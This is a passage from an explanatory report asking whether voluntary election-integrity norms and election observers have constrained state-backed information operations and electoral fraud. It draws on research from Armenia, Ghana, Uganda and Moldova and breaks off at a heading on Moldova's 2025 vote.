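# Have voluntary election-integrity norms ever constrained state-backed information operations?

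## What soft law, information operations and constraint mean here

Election-integrity norms are rules of conduct that governments, observer groups and technology companies adopt to protect elections from fraud and foreign meddling. Many are voluntary. Observer groups sign codes on how to judge a vote, governments declare that they will stay out of one another's elections, and companies pledge to remove fake accounts or label material made with artificial intelligence (AI). Breaking a voluntary rule brings criticism, but no court enforces it. Several governments, Russia's most visibly, have run covert campaigns to sway voters abroad. The factual question is whether the voluntary rules ever made a government drop or shrink such a campaign. The answer matters beyond elections because much of the international effort to make AI safe also relies on voluntary commitments. The terms need careful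 definition because a company can fully keep its pledge while the government running a campaign continues it.

### Soft law and harder instruments

Soft law means written rules or pledges that parties accept publicly but that no court or treaty body can enforce. Lawyers have no agreed definition, but the usual one, according to Shelton (2008) in *Soft Law*, covers any written international instrument, other than a treaty, that contains principles, standards or other statements of expected behaviour. Examples include UN General Assembly resolutions, summit declarations and codes of conduct, which can also be directed at companies, whereas treaties rarely bind them. A norm is a looser concept, a shared expectation about proper conduct whose breach brings criticism or loss of standing. It need not be written down, and a written pledge does not reflect a norm if nobody expects the signatories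 to keep it.

Harder instruments work through compulsion. A treaty creates legal obligations between the states that join it. A statute binds people and firms within a country's jurisdiction, and a prosecution applies it to named individuals, who risk prison if the police can reach them. Sanctions freeze a target's assets or forbid others to do business with it, whether or not the target agreed to a rule. Shelton reports that law and soft law are commonly distinguished by whether a breach has legal or political consequences, but she adds that these consequences are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a government that recalls its ambassador may be punishing an illegal act or only showing displeasure.

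*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) explains why states make written promises but declare them non-binding. Breaking a binding rule does a state more harm, through lost reputation, retaliation, or partners that stop complying too. These consequences deter violations, but they leave both sides worse off when violations happen anyway, so states sometimes prefer a non-binding promise. Such promises can still hold. In 1982 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would not ratify SALT II, a 1979 treaty on nuclear arms, yet both kept to its terms for several years, each on condition that the other did. Promises about covert campaigns lack this reciprocal support because neither side can readily see whether the other is complying.

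### Information operations, influence and interference

A state-backed information operation is a covert or deceptive campaign to shape public opinion that a government runs, pays for or directs. Sometimes the government hires an influence-for-hire firm, a private company that sells deceptive campaigns, which puts another layer between the government and the audience. The deception is often about who is speaking rather than what they say. *Analysing Enablers and Incentives of Election-Related Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (Sicurella and Morača, 2025) explains that the European Union defines foreign information manipulation by manipulative behaviour, not false content. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) likewise classes a campaign as unacceptable if it spreads true information but hides its origin. A state broadcaster speaking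 under its own name therefore falls outside the definition, however slanted its reports.

Two recurring responses to these operations are attribution and takedowns. Attribution means publicly naming who is behind an operation, with or without evidence or penalties. A takedown is a platform's removal of a network of accounts for deceptive coordination, which Facebook (now Meta) calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

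Trying to change voters' minds differs from tampering with the vote. In the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), US intelligence agencies define "election influence" as any effort by a foreign government to affect an election, and "election interference" as the part of it that targets registration, the casting and counting of ballots, or the reporting of results. Treating the two as separate is clearer, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* did so in October 2026. Its examples of interference include bomb threats to polling places and ransomware attacks on voting data. Russia did some of both in 2016. Its operatives posed as Americans on social media and released emails stolen from Democratic Party officials, which was influence, and hacked into state and local electoral boards, which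 was interference.

The choice of term can reverse the conclusion. In 2020 the US agencies saw no sign that any foreign actor had tried to alter the voting process, but concluded with high confidence that Russia and Iran had both run influence campaigns.

### The non-intervention rule

Customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding, forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs. The standard account of this rule comes from the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in its 1986 judgment on US support for armed rebels in Nicaragua. An act breaches the rule if it uses coercion and bears on a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political system. Elections are plainly such a matter, but the coercion requirement makes the rule hard to apply to information operations.

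Lipovský (2024), in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*, argues that coercion need not involve force. A state that hacked a foreign counting system and changed the totals would breach the rule, because the target would lose control over who fills its offices. A campaign of fake accounts acts on voters, who then mark their own ballots, so any pressure on the state itself is indirect. Its defenders can also call it participation in a debate that leaves each voter's will free. The court's 1986 judgment gives them some support, since the judges held that cutting off trade and aid did not breach the rule. Lipovský thinks that one brief sentence about economic pressure cannot settle the matter, and that a campaign could count as coercion if it were closely enough linked to a changed result. He concedes that states have not yet confirmed this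 reading.

The more common position is to doubt that influence operations aimed at voters amount to coercion. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, concludes in *Prohibition of intervention*, part of a legal toolkit, that such operations against a hypothetical state's electorate would likely fall short of it. Corn makes a serious argument for the opposite view in *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*. Domestic law makes fraud a crime because deceiving people defeats their free will as surely as threatening them does, and he proposes that states read coercion the same way. *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-Intervention Principle* (2020) goes further and treats disinformation aimed at voters as already covered by the existing rule. The German government takes a narrower position, that disinformation may be akin to coercion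 if it deliberately incites riots and so impedes voting.

Customary law depends on how states behave and what they accept. *Information Operations and the Question of Illegitimate Interference under International Law* (2020) surveys state practice and finds too little uniformity to conclude that the law had become stricter. States have also generally rejected proposals to ban propaganda aimed at other countries, as Corn notes, and the great powers have obvious reasons to keep the option. A government targeted by a covert campaign therefore cannot confidently call it illegal under international law. It can appeal to soft law, such as the UN's voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, or use its own courts and sanctions.

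### How often states intervene

The best count of how states have behaved comes from the political scientist Dov Levin's *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016). Levin searched archives, memoirs, congressional inquiries and newspapers for cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help or hurt one side in a foreign election. To count, an act had to be deliberate and carry a significant cost, such as secret campaign money, a public threat to withdraw aid, or the covert spreading of scandal about a candidate. Friendly remarks and ordinary election monitoring did not count. This category is wider than information operations.

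Levin found 117 interventions in 60 countries between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They occurred in 11.3% of the 937 competitive national elections for executive office in that period. In 64.1% of cases, the public of the target country did not know about the intervention before election day. In about 44%, the same power had intervened in that country before. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended the data to 2014 and rechecked the earlier years, which raised the number of cases by 37.4%.

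Officials who defended these interventions long afterwards often said that the other side was doing the same. Levin found only seven elections in which the two powers backed opposing sides. Some officials may have wrongly believed that a rival operation existed, but the figure still weakens the idea that a mutual promise to abstain would have removed the main motive.

Soft law already existed for part of this period. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state may use economic, political or other measures to coerce another, and Soviet interventions peaked in the same decade. American interventions fell after the Vietnam War and rose again in the early 1980s. Levin matches both patterns to the rise and fall of each power's general activity abroad, and the declaration plays no visible part in that account. Nobody knows how many interventions there would have been without it.

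### Five grades of constraint

Constraint means a change in conduct that would not have happened without the norm. It comes in degrees, and the conduct of foreign governments around the 2020 US election, as the National Intelligence Council described it, includes an example of each.

| Grade | What the operator does | Example from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Gives up the conduct, or plans it and never starts | China considered a campaign to change the outcome of the presidential race and did not launch it |
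| Reduced | Does less of it | Russia made no persistent attempt to break into election systems, as it had in 2016 |
| Displaced | Keeps the aim but moves to a method, place or time that the norm does not reach | A Russian troll farm, an operation whose staff post under false identities, set up short-lived branches in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria |
| Made costlier | Carries on with more expense, effort or risk | Public exposure and sanctions probably made it harder for Russia and Iran to operate deniably |
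| Unchanged | Carries on as before | Russia again ran influence operations against one of the two main presidential candidates |

Russia appears in four of the five rows, so each grade has to apply to a kind of conduct rather than a country. The examples show what operators did, but not that a voluntary norm was the reason. The troll farm probably moved because US companies and law enforcement kept shutting down its accounts. The agencies judged that China wanted stable relations with Washington and saw neither candidate as worth the risk of getting caught, though the senior intelligence officer for cyber matters dissented and thought China had taken some steps against Donald Trump. A norm may contribute to the fear of getting caught, since exposure hurts only if others disapprove, but fear of sanctions would produce the same caution.

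Whether an operation counts as stopped or displaced can depend on how widely one looks. In 2002, after a public outcry, the Pentagon closed its Office of Strategic Influence, which had reportedly planted stories in foreign media. Yadav and colleagues recount that the US military later continued the practice by secretly paying Iraqi newspapers to print articles written by American troops.

### Three obstacles to measurement

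Takedown statistics are the most common figures on information operations, and they measure detection as well as activity. The number of takedowns equals the number of active networks multiplied by the share that platforms find, and only the product is public. In an invented example, 100 covert networks operate in the first year and platforms find 20% of them, so they announce 20 takedowns. The next year only 80 networks operate, but the platforms have better tools and find 50%, so they announce 40. Takedowns have doubled although activity has fallen by a fifth, and the number of undetected networks has halved from 80 to 40. In the third year the platforms dismiss most of their investigators and find only 10% of 120 networks. They announce 12 takedowns, the fewest of the three years, although that year has the most active networks and the most that go undetected.

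The same problem affects governments' own counts. US agencies tracked a broader array of foreign actors in 2020 than in earlier elections, and the National Intelligence Council gave closer attention as one possible explanation. The second Trump administration has since cut back much of the earlier work against foreign influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so US counts may now miss more operations. Counts for recent years may also be low because evidence of covert operations can take years to emerge. Levin ended his first dataset in 2000, well over a decade before publication, to allow for this delay.

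The effect of norms is also hard to measure because there is no comparison group. A UN declaration applies to all states from the same day, so researchers cannot compare Russia with a similar state that the declaration does not cover. Comparing one election with the next is a poor substitute, because the candidates, the stakes and the defences all change. The intelligence assessment describes the change in Russia's conduct towards voting systems in 2020 but does not explain it. Russia's restraint might reflect better security, a judgment that persuasion worked well enough, fear of retaliation, or some regard for a norm against tampering with vote counts.

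Voluntary norms usually arrive together with sanctions, prosecutions or secret countermeasures, which makes their separate effect hard to identify. A 2018 US executive order requires an intelligence assessment after each federal election and sanctions on those who interfered, so by 2020 a foreign operator faced penalties as well as disapproval. Secret measures are harder to account for because they leave no public date to check against. Corn mentions reported operations by US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to counter Russian interference in the 2018 midterm elections. An outsider who noticed fewer Russian posts that November could easily have credited diplomacy with what a military unit had done. In Corn's account, Russian influence operations as a whole did not decline.

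Some evidence can still separate a norm's effect from that of other pressures that accompany it. An operator's internal documents or later testimony may show why its conduct changed. A state may also change conduct that the norm covers while continuing similar, equally punishable conduct, or change course before anyone has threatened it. Without such evidence, a fall in activity after a pledge does not show that the pledge caused it.

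### Changed votes and changed operators

Whether an operation changed votes is a separate question from whether a norm changed the operator's behavior. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Levin, 2017) estimated that an intervention raised the vote share of the side it helped by about 3% on average, and that open interventions worked better than covert ones. Its cases include money, aid and public threats, so the average is weak evidence about a network of fake accounts. The usual conclusion about modern online campaigns is that nobody can isolate their effect, and the US assessment of 2020 did not try to.

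Whether a norm constrains a campaign and whether the campaign wins votes are separate questions. A government may ignore every norm and still win no votes because its campaign is clumsy and reaches few people. A norm may also restrain a government whose campaign would have failed anyway. The questions are related, though, because a government that believes its campaigns win elections will put up with more criticism to keep running them, whether or not the belief is true.

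## Election observers and the governments that invite them

Researchers can measure the effects of election observation more directly than those of any other voluntary norm, because observers visit some polling stations and not others. UN declarations offer no such comparison group. In some countries, researchers have even assigned observers to stations at random. The norm concerns how a government runs its own elections, so these studies are direct evidence about fraud at home but only indirect evidence about covert campaigns abroad. They do cover an unusual situation, in which rulers with strong reasons to cheat let outsiders watch.

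### The Copenhagen Document and the Declaration of Principles

European governments put the norm in writing in June 1990, as communist rule was collapsing in the east. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), met in Copenhagen, and both the Soviet Union and the United States took part. In the CSCE's *Document of the Copenhagen Meeting* (1990), which is soft law rather than a treaty, the states promised to hold free elections at reasonable intervals, count and report votes honestly, keep intimidation out of campaigns and let the winners take office. They also issued a standing invitation to observers from any other member state, and from private organisations that wished to come, as far as national law allowed. Because a government writes its own national law, it can easily use that last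 condition to keep observers out.

The *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005) is a set of promises made by observers. More than 20 organisations initially endorsed it, including the African Union, the Carter Center (an American charity), the OSCE's election office and the UN Secretariat, but no national government did. Endorsers promise to keep anyone with a political or financial conflict of interest off their missions, refuse money from the host government, publish findings promptly, and judge the whole electoral process without giving too much weight to election day. They should also stay away from a clearly undemocratic election if people are likely to take their presence as approval. EODS, an EU project that supports election observers, reprints the text in *Good Practice*.

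The Declaration also lists conditions that a host government must meet before a mission begins. The government has to invite observers early enough for them to study the preparations, let them travel anywhere and speak to anyone involved, leave the choice of observers to the organisation, and take no reprisals against people who help them. An organisation can ask the host to sign a memorandum with these guarantees. If the host refuses, the organisation can only decline to send a mission or complain publicly.

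According to UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025), the number of endorsers had grown from 21 to 54 by December 2025, when they met and reaffirmed the principles. This growth is weak evidence of how host governments behave, since an organisation can keep every promise in the Declaration while the government it is observing steals the election.

### Why governments that cheat invite observers

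Many rulers who plan to rig a vote invite observers, despite having an obvious reason to keep them out. Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, lists Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe, Alexander Lukashenko and Slobodan Milošević among those who sought reputable observers and then drew international condemnation for fraud.

Hyde argues that inviting observers works as a signal. Foreign governments and investors want to direct aid, trade, investment and membership of international organisations towards countries that are becoming democratic, but they cannot see a ruler's intentions. A ruler who means to hold an honest vote can show it by inviting observers, because a ruler planning fraud would risk exposure by doing the same. Once outsiders reward these invitations, rulers who intend to cheat also invite observers, hoping to gain the rewards and either hide the fraud or withstand the criticism.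 When most governments invite observers, outsiders take a refusal as a sign of fraud, so even rulers who would prefer a world without observers have to let them in. Hyde argues that the norm did not need activists or powerful states to push for it.

Expectations about election observers changed greatly between 1958 and 2009. In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the Organization of American States and the United Nations to observe his country's election, and both declined, saying they lacked the facilities. By 2006 observers were attending more than 80% of the world's elections. When Iran held a disputed presidential election without international observers in 2009, politicians and newspapers in many countries treated their absence as grounds for suspicion.

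It is debatable how much of this the norm explains. In another paper, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, Hyde points out that observers became better at catching fraud during the 1990s and more willing to condemn it. Inviting them had therefore become riskier, and without a norm the share of observed elections should have begun to fall by the end of the decade, but it kept rising. However, donors were also tying more benefits to democracy in those years, so rulers who did not care what others expected might have invited observers to get those benefits. Under either explanation, many rulers did something they would have preferred to avoid. That is constraint in the sense used here, but it applies to the decision to invite observers and does not show whether those rulers also cheated less.

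### Armenia, 2003

Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, used Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which President Robert Kocharian was seeking re-election, to test whether observers affect election results. International observers had gone to polling stations almost at random, which made the election a natural experiment, similar to a randomised trial but not designed as one. If the observed and unobserved stations were alike beforehand, any difference in their results should come from the observers.

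In the first round observers visited 42% of polling stations, and Kocharian's share of the vote was on average 5.8 percentage points lower there than elsewhere. Hyde multiplied the two figures to estimate the national effect:

0.42 × 5.8 ≈ 2.44 percentage points

Kocharian fell only 0.52 percentage points short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Observers may therefore have forced the runoff, although he won it and stayed in office. Kelley (2012) notes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the election as a whole was still fraudulent.

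Observers were not assigned to polling stations perfectly at random. Outside the region around the capital, observers in the second round were twice as likely to visit a station if they had been there in the first, probably because some stations were easier to reach. If voters near good roads liked Kocharian less, part of the gap would not be due to observers. Hyde also considers whether observers sought out stations where they expected trouble. That would have made the measured effect too small, because those stations would have started with more fraud.

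A harder problem is that a party may move its fraud to another station when an observer appears. Suppose it had planned to add 100 false ballots at each of two stations. An observer turns up at one, so the party adds none there and sends 50 of those ballots to the other. The unobserved station now has 150 more false ballots than the observed one, but total fraud has fallen by only 50. Comparing the two stations would overstate the observer's effect threefold. Armenia's results can't show how much of the gap arose this way, and researchers working in Ghana designed experiments to measure this kind of shift.

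### Fraud that moved: Ghana, 2008 and 2012

Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, studied voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election. A party that wants to add ballots on election day needs extra names on the register, or turnout will look impossibly high. The electoral commission had expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million, and the register ended up with more names than the official estimate of the country's adult population. Some of the surplus came from people who had lost their voter cards and wrongly registered again, but the two main parties also accused each other of bussing in supporters.

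The researchers worked with CODEO, a Ghanaian coalition of observer groups. They randomly chose which constituencies would get observers, then which areas within those constituencies. This let them compare unobserved areas near an observer with unobserved areas in constituencies that had none. Within the observed constituencies, the voter register grew about one-sixth less in areas with an observer than in areas without. Part of this difference arose because some registrations moved to neighbouring areas. But constituencies with observers also had smaller increases overall, so observers seem to have prevented some of the fraud.

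False registration in Ghana can bring up to a year in prison, but the authorities hardly ever prosecute it. Party agents who avoided the observers were therefore probably more worried about embarrassment or a rival's complaint than about the courts. That makes the result unusually good evidence that being watched deters people, apart from any fear of prosecution.

A second experiment, at Ghana's 2012 election, covered polling day. According to Hanson's summary for the research network EGAP, *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, the researchers placed observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of the polling stations in a constituency, choosing both the percentage and the stations at random. They measured fraud by checking public counts for more ballots than voters or more voters than names on the register, so they did not depend on what observers noticed. Observed stations were about 60% less likely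 to have fraud. Even where observers were most numerous, overvoting at the remaining stations rose by only 13%, so the observers reduced fraud overall.

The average combines sharply different local results. Where the two parties competed closely, fraud fell even at stations without an observer. In party strongholds, fraud moved to unobserved stations on a large scale, probably because local agents knew the area and had people to call on. However, *Electoral fraud or violence*, an article on the same election, reports that party activists in competitive areas moved violence to stations without observers, which takes less local organisation than moving fraud.

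The observers in both experiments were Ghanaians, and the people cheating were party agents from both sides. Foreign missions have far fewer people, with an average of 80 observers on election day by Kelley's count, and they usually spend only a few weeks in the country. Displacement is therefore probably easier under foreign observation, though neither experiment tested this.

### Letters to polling officials: Uganda, 2011

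Observers do many things at once, so it is hard to know which of them deters fraud. In *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*, Callen, Gibson and colleagues (2016) tested one of them on its own, announcing that someone will check the results. On the day of Uganda's 2011 election, they delivered letters to officials at randomly chosen polling centres in a sample of 1,001. One letter told officials that researchers would return to photograph the results sheet, which the law requires officials to post in public, and compare it with the national electoral commission's figures. Another reminded them that false reporting could bring a fine of about $1,000 or five years in prison. A third contained both messages, and the remaining centres got no letter.

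Officials had posted no tally at 77.5% of the centres in the sample. Receiving any letter lowered that rate by 10.8 percentage points outside the war-affected north, and by 5.6 points when the north was included. People who invent numbers choose neighbouring digits, as in 34 or 21, more often than chance would produce. Letters made such pairs about 8 points less common in the last two digits of the winner's official total.

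Warning officials about prison worked no better than telling them a photograph would be taken, and doing both did not reliably add anything. The penalties applied at every centre, whether or not the letter mentioned them, so an official who read only about the photograph could still have feared prosecution. The result therefore does not show that exposure works without punishment.

The effect on the result was much weaker. The researchers detected no fall in President Yoweri Museveni's vote in the full sample. When they removed the centres where his vote was highest and lowest, it fell by about 3% under the photograph letter. They also compared the tallies posted at some centres with the commission's final figures. Outside the north, the photograph letter reduced Museveni's votes on the posted sheets by about 30, from an average of 307, but the reduction was smaller in the official results.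 Callen and colleagues think more senior commission officials may have added votes back, partly undoing an improvement in how polling staff behaved. They have no direct evidence of this, and the centres that posted a tally are not a random sample.

### What Kelley's comparison of elections can and cannot show

Station-by-station experiments cannot show whether observers change who governs. Kelley collected data on 1,324 national elections between 1975 and 2004, about a third of which had observers, and coded more than 40,000 pages of observers' documents. US State Department human rights reports supplied comparable information on elections without observers.

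Kelley also graded the observer organisations, rating as high-quality those that had criticised highly problematic elections at least half the time. Kelley calls this cut-off arbitrary but clear. The high-quality monitors included the OSCE, the European Commission, the Carter Center and the Organization of American States. The comparison below leaves out one-party states, countries already rated free, first multiparty elections, and elections held just after a war or coup. Turnover means the governing side lost power.

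| Monitors present | Elections with turnover | Elections of acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 35% | 61% |
| Low-quality | 15% | 49% |
| None | 12% | 48% |

Elections with lenient monitors look almost the same as elections with none. The figures do not establish that strict monitors nearly triple the chance that a government loses power, because monitors were not assigned to countries at random. Governments choose whom to invite, and a ruler who is prepared to lose has less to fear from a strict organisation. Organisations also choose where to go, and under the Declaration of Principles they should avoid clearly undemocratic elections. An organisation that follows this advice will attend better elections than average even if it deters no fraud.

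Selection alone could produce a large gap in turnover between monitored and unmonitored elections. Suppose that monitors have no effect, and that turnover happens in 40% of elections under reforming governments and 10% under entrenched ones. If reformers hold 80% of the elections with strict monitors and 10% of the unmonitored ones, turnover will be 34% with strict monitors and 13% without monitors, which is very close to the real figures.

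Selection can also work in the other direction. Kelley reports that donors and member states often press organisations to observe countries with little chance of becoming democratic. Such missions would make strict monitors look less effective than they are. Kelley describes a dilemma in which the countries most receptive to observers' advice need it least.

A common statistical remedy is matching, in which a researcher pairs each observed election with an unobserved one that has similar recorded traits, such as income or past fraud. Kelley (2011) used matching to study opposition boycotts and found that observers deter them only if the observers are reputable. Beaulieu and Hyde had earlier concluded, as Good Authority reports, that observers make boycotts more likely, because an opposition party has most to lose from a rigged election that foreigners then certify. The two findings may be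 compatible if the second depends on how easily observers can be fooled. Matching cannot account for traits nobody recorded, and the most important one here is a ruler's private willingness to lose.

Kelley argues that monitoring helps where a country is already in transition, where its citizens are demanding change, and where foreign governments are willing to use their leverage. It achieves little amid violence, in winner-take-all systems, or against leaders who do not intend to give up power.

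### Manipulation before election day

A ruler can also move manipulation to a time when few observers are in the country. In *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012), Simpser and Donno examined 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Obsolete Observers?*, they found that high-quality monitoring was "robustly associated" with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom.

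Their explanation is that rulers who can no longer safely stuff ballot boxes turn to methods that observers are less likely to criticise, such as controlling broadcasters or pressing public employees to campaign. These methods do more lasting damage than ballot stuffing, which corrupts a single count, because the broadcaster or civil service stays under the ruler's control until the next election and beyond.

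Armenia, the setting of Hyde's encouraging result, is one of their examples. After the OSCE condemned the 2003 election, Kocharian's government relied on biased media coverage and pressure on state employees. Its allies won the 2007 parliamentary election, and observers judged the vote acceptable. Violence may follow the same pattern. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, summarises research linking observers to calmer election days but also to stronger incentives for violence in the months before.

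Foreign governments add to the problem by reacting mainly to what happens on polling day. During Ukraine's 2004 presidential campaign the authorities cracked down on independent news media, and someone poisoned the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. The United States and the European Union did not condemn the election until evidence of falsified votes appeared.

Selection affects this study as much as Kelley's. Strict monitors may go to countries where institutions are already under strain, and those institutions might have declined anyway. The reported association remains after various statistical checks, but it may not be causal. In Armenia, the same government changed its methods within four years of being criticised, which is suggestive but does not show that the criticism caused the change. Simpser and Donno do not recommend abolishing observation, since they think it keeps rulers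 from going back to ballot stuffing.

### Low-quality monitors as false compliance

A government that finds strict observers inconvenient can also invite lenient ones. *Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) defines low-quality monitors, also called shadow or zombie monitors, as groups neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such groups may send a handful of people for election day alone, visit few or no polling stations, and praise the vote before the polls have closed. Their names sound official, and their delegations often include retired politicians of some standing.

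Bush and colleagues compiled the most complete list of observer groups so far, identifying 141 active between 2000 and 2020. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in their data in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable, and by the end of the period the two kinds attended about the same number of elections.

Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020 shows how a government can gain favourable verdicts from some observers even when others criticise the vote. The OSCE concluded in its 42-page final report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, called the vote competitive, open and free in a 10-page report. A third organisation, GUAM, declared that the election had met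 the OSCE's own standards.

Russia is the main sponsor of alternative election observers. In the early 2000s, protests followed flawed elections in several post-Soviet countries, in some cases after OSCE observers had condemned the vote. Russia accused the OSCE of double standards and backed alternatives. In 2002 the CIS adopted its own framework for observing elections, and CIS-EMO, nominally a non-governmental organisation, started work in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod. CIS-EMO's reports closely match those of the CIS. In 2018 people with ties to the Russian government helped to create AFRIC, which has observed elections in Mozambique, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

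AFRIC comes close to being an information operation. It presents itself as independent, but people linked to a government helped set it up, and it exists to influence what the public believes about foreign elections. The norm of election observation made this possible, because a favourable verdict helps a ruler only if people care what observers say.

Countries are more likely to host low-quality monitors if they have closer ties to Russia or belong to regional organisations made up mostly of autocracies. Ties to China make no measurable difference. Authoritarian rule at home explains less than one might expect, since South Africa and Ukraine have also hosted such monitors. Some organisations appear rigorous. The Southern African Development Community trains its observers and has a code of conduct for them, but its member states do not let it publish final reports. The Community has not signed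 the Declaration of Principles, although its parliamentary forum has.

The monitors' usefulness depends on whom they convince. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, presented a fictional disputed election in Kenya to about 1,000 Kenyan citizens and some 200 current and former US foreign policy officials. A critical report from credible observers lowered both groups' opinion of the election. The fictional government then either attacked the observers' credibility or pointed to praise from a lenient monitor. Neither reply improved the Kenyan citizens' opinion overall, but both partly restored the US officials' opinion and made them less inclined to punish the government, for example by suspending aid. Attacking the observers also caused some backlash in the policies that officials preferred, while citing the lenient monitor did not.

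This was a simulation with a small group of officials, and people elsewhere may respond differently. Bush and colleagues mention research in Tunisia, where observers from the Arab League, whose members are mostly authoritarian, raised confidence in an election more than stricter observers from the European Union and the United States did. Still, the simulation result matters for Hyde's account, in which rulers invite observers to gain rewards from foreign officials, because compliant monitors appear able to sway those officials.

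Credible observers can make mistakes. In 2019 the Organization of American States alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's vote count, which contributed to President Evo Morales's removal from office. Later analyses questioned the allegation. Kelley's grades measure an organisation's willingness to criticise, not its accuracy, although Kelley found no case of observers inventing fraud in the data to 2004.

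### How much observers constrain, and whom

The evidence indicates that observers reduce election-day fraud at the polling stations they visit. In Ghana, they reduced it nationally, even after accounting for fraud that moved elsewhere. Real reductions are most likely under governments in transition that face an organised opposition and need Western aid or membership of Western-led organisations. The most prominent successes Kelley describes, including Panama in 1989 and Ukraine in 2004, came during political openings that observers could reinforce.

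Observers displace an entrenched ruler's fraud more than they constrain it. The fraud moves to party strongholds, to the months before the vote, or perhaps to the offices where officials add up the results, and the ruler may invite a friendly monitor to praise the rest of the election. Observers also make cheating harder, since a ruler must manage broadcasters, civil servants and several observer delegations where a few stuffed ballot boxes might once have been enough. None of the studies shows that observers made a determined government stop cheating.

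Rulers invite observers largely because aid, trade and membership in international organizations depend on looking democratic, and a critical report does the most damage when a donor acts on it. Outsiders use the norm of inviting observers to help decide who has earned those benefits, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the benefits themselves. The norm also weakens when a ruler can get investment, military help or surveillance technology from Moscow instead.

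A foreign government that runs a covert campaign in another country's election is not part of this bargain. It did not invite the observers, does not seek their endorsement, and loses no aid if their report is critical. The report assesses the host's election, and the host may be the campaign's victim. Observers can still describe a foreign campaign in public, and they have written guidelines for monitoring campaigns online, but they control no access that they could withhold from the government behind it.

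## Observers facing a foreign operation: Moldova, 2024 and 2025

Moldova, a former Soviet republic between Romania and Ukraine, held national votes in October 2024 and September 2025. Observers reported serious foreign interference in both, and Moldovan authorities traced the 2025 operation to Russia. The country has been a candidate for European Union membership since 2022, and many voters saw the elections as a choice about whether to continue toward membership. If public criticism by observers deters a foreign government, the 2025 operation should have been smaller than the one in 2024.

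### How observers follow an online campaign

Election observers can watch a ballot box from inside a polling station, but they can't watch a campaign run through thousands of accounts from any single place. ODIHR, the OSCE's election office, set out its approach to observing online campaigns in *Guidelines for Observation of Election Campaigns on Social Networks* (2021). A political analyst on the mission picks the platforms that matter in the country, selects a limited number of accounts belonging to candidates, parties, officials and the most prominent influencers, and follows them from accounts the mission has created. The analyst also interviews parties, regulators, civic groups and, where possible, the platforms.

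Counting is harder because popular accounts come and go and platforms delete posts, and a tally of fake posts means little without the total number of posts. ODIHR therefore advises analysts not to base their assessment mainly on numbers.

Privacy rules also limit what observers can monitor. Observers who follow the Declaration of Principles' *Guidelines to observe and assess online election campaigns* (2022) read only public posts, avoid anonymous accounts and stay out of private groups. Both sets of guidelines leave out messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. These rules are sensible for observers visiting another country, but they exclude the channels that an organiser of bribes is most likely to use. The Declaration of Principles guidelines also acknowledge that observers may struggle to trace the money behind online campaigns or manipulation by foreign actors.

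EODS's *EU EOM Guidelines for Observing Online Election-Related Content* (2025), written for the EU's own missions, cover the legal rules, the country's digital media, information manipulation, and the contestants' campaigning and advertising. Monitors study manipulation by tracking lists of accounts, hashtags and keywords, and judging whether a story stays within a small circle or spreads across platforms. They can do this only while the mission is in the country. EODS concedes that EU missions lack the capacity to monitor foreign manipulation campaigns directly, so they often exchange information with other EU bodies.

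Observers can therefore measure a candidate's open campaign themselves, but for a covert campaign they depend largely on police, intelligence services, platforms, journalists and local civic groups.

### The presidential vote and referendum of 2024

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted in the first round of a presidential election and in a referendum on writing the goal of EU membership into the constitution. The referendum passed, and President Maia Sandu, who supports membership, won the run-off on 3 November.

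Several observer missions reported foreign interference. The OSCE opened its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2024) with concerns about "illicit foreign interference" and disinformation, which it judged to have affected the integrity of the process. The opening did not name a country. ENEMO, a network of citizen observer groups from former communist countries, described "massive malign foreign interference attempts" in its own *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2024).

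According to Moldpres' *IRI observation mission says elections in Moldova held with unprecedented interferences*, observers from the International Republican Institute, an American organisation, reported that the interference worked mainly through vote buying, alongside propaganda, illegal party funding and cyberattacks. They also reported that many Moldovans had worked with Ilan Şor, a fugitive Moldovan politician. In 2023, a court sentenced Şor in his absence to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering, and the Constitutional Court banned his party.

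The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Moldova's well-managed presidential run-off offered voters genuine choice despite legal deficiencies* (2024) reported that foreign interference and vote buying "continued to reverberate" in the run-off campaign. But the run-off came only two weeks after the first statements, too soon for a fair test, since organisers had presumably already recruited people and moved money. The parliamentary election eleven months later is a better test.

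### The parliamentary vote of September 2025

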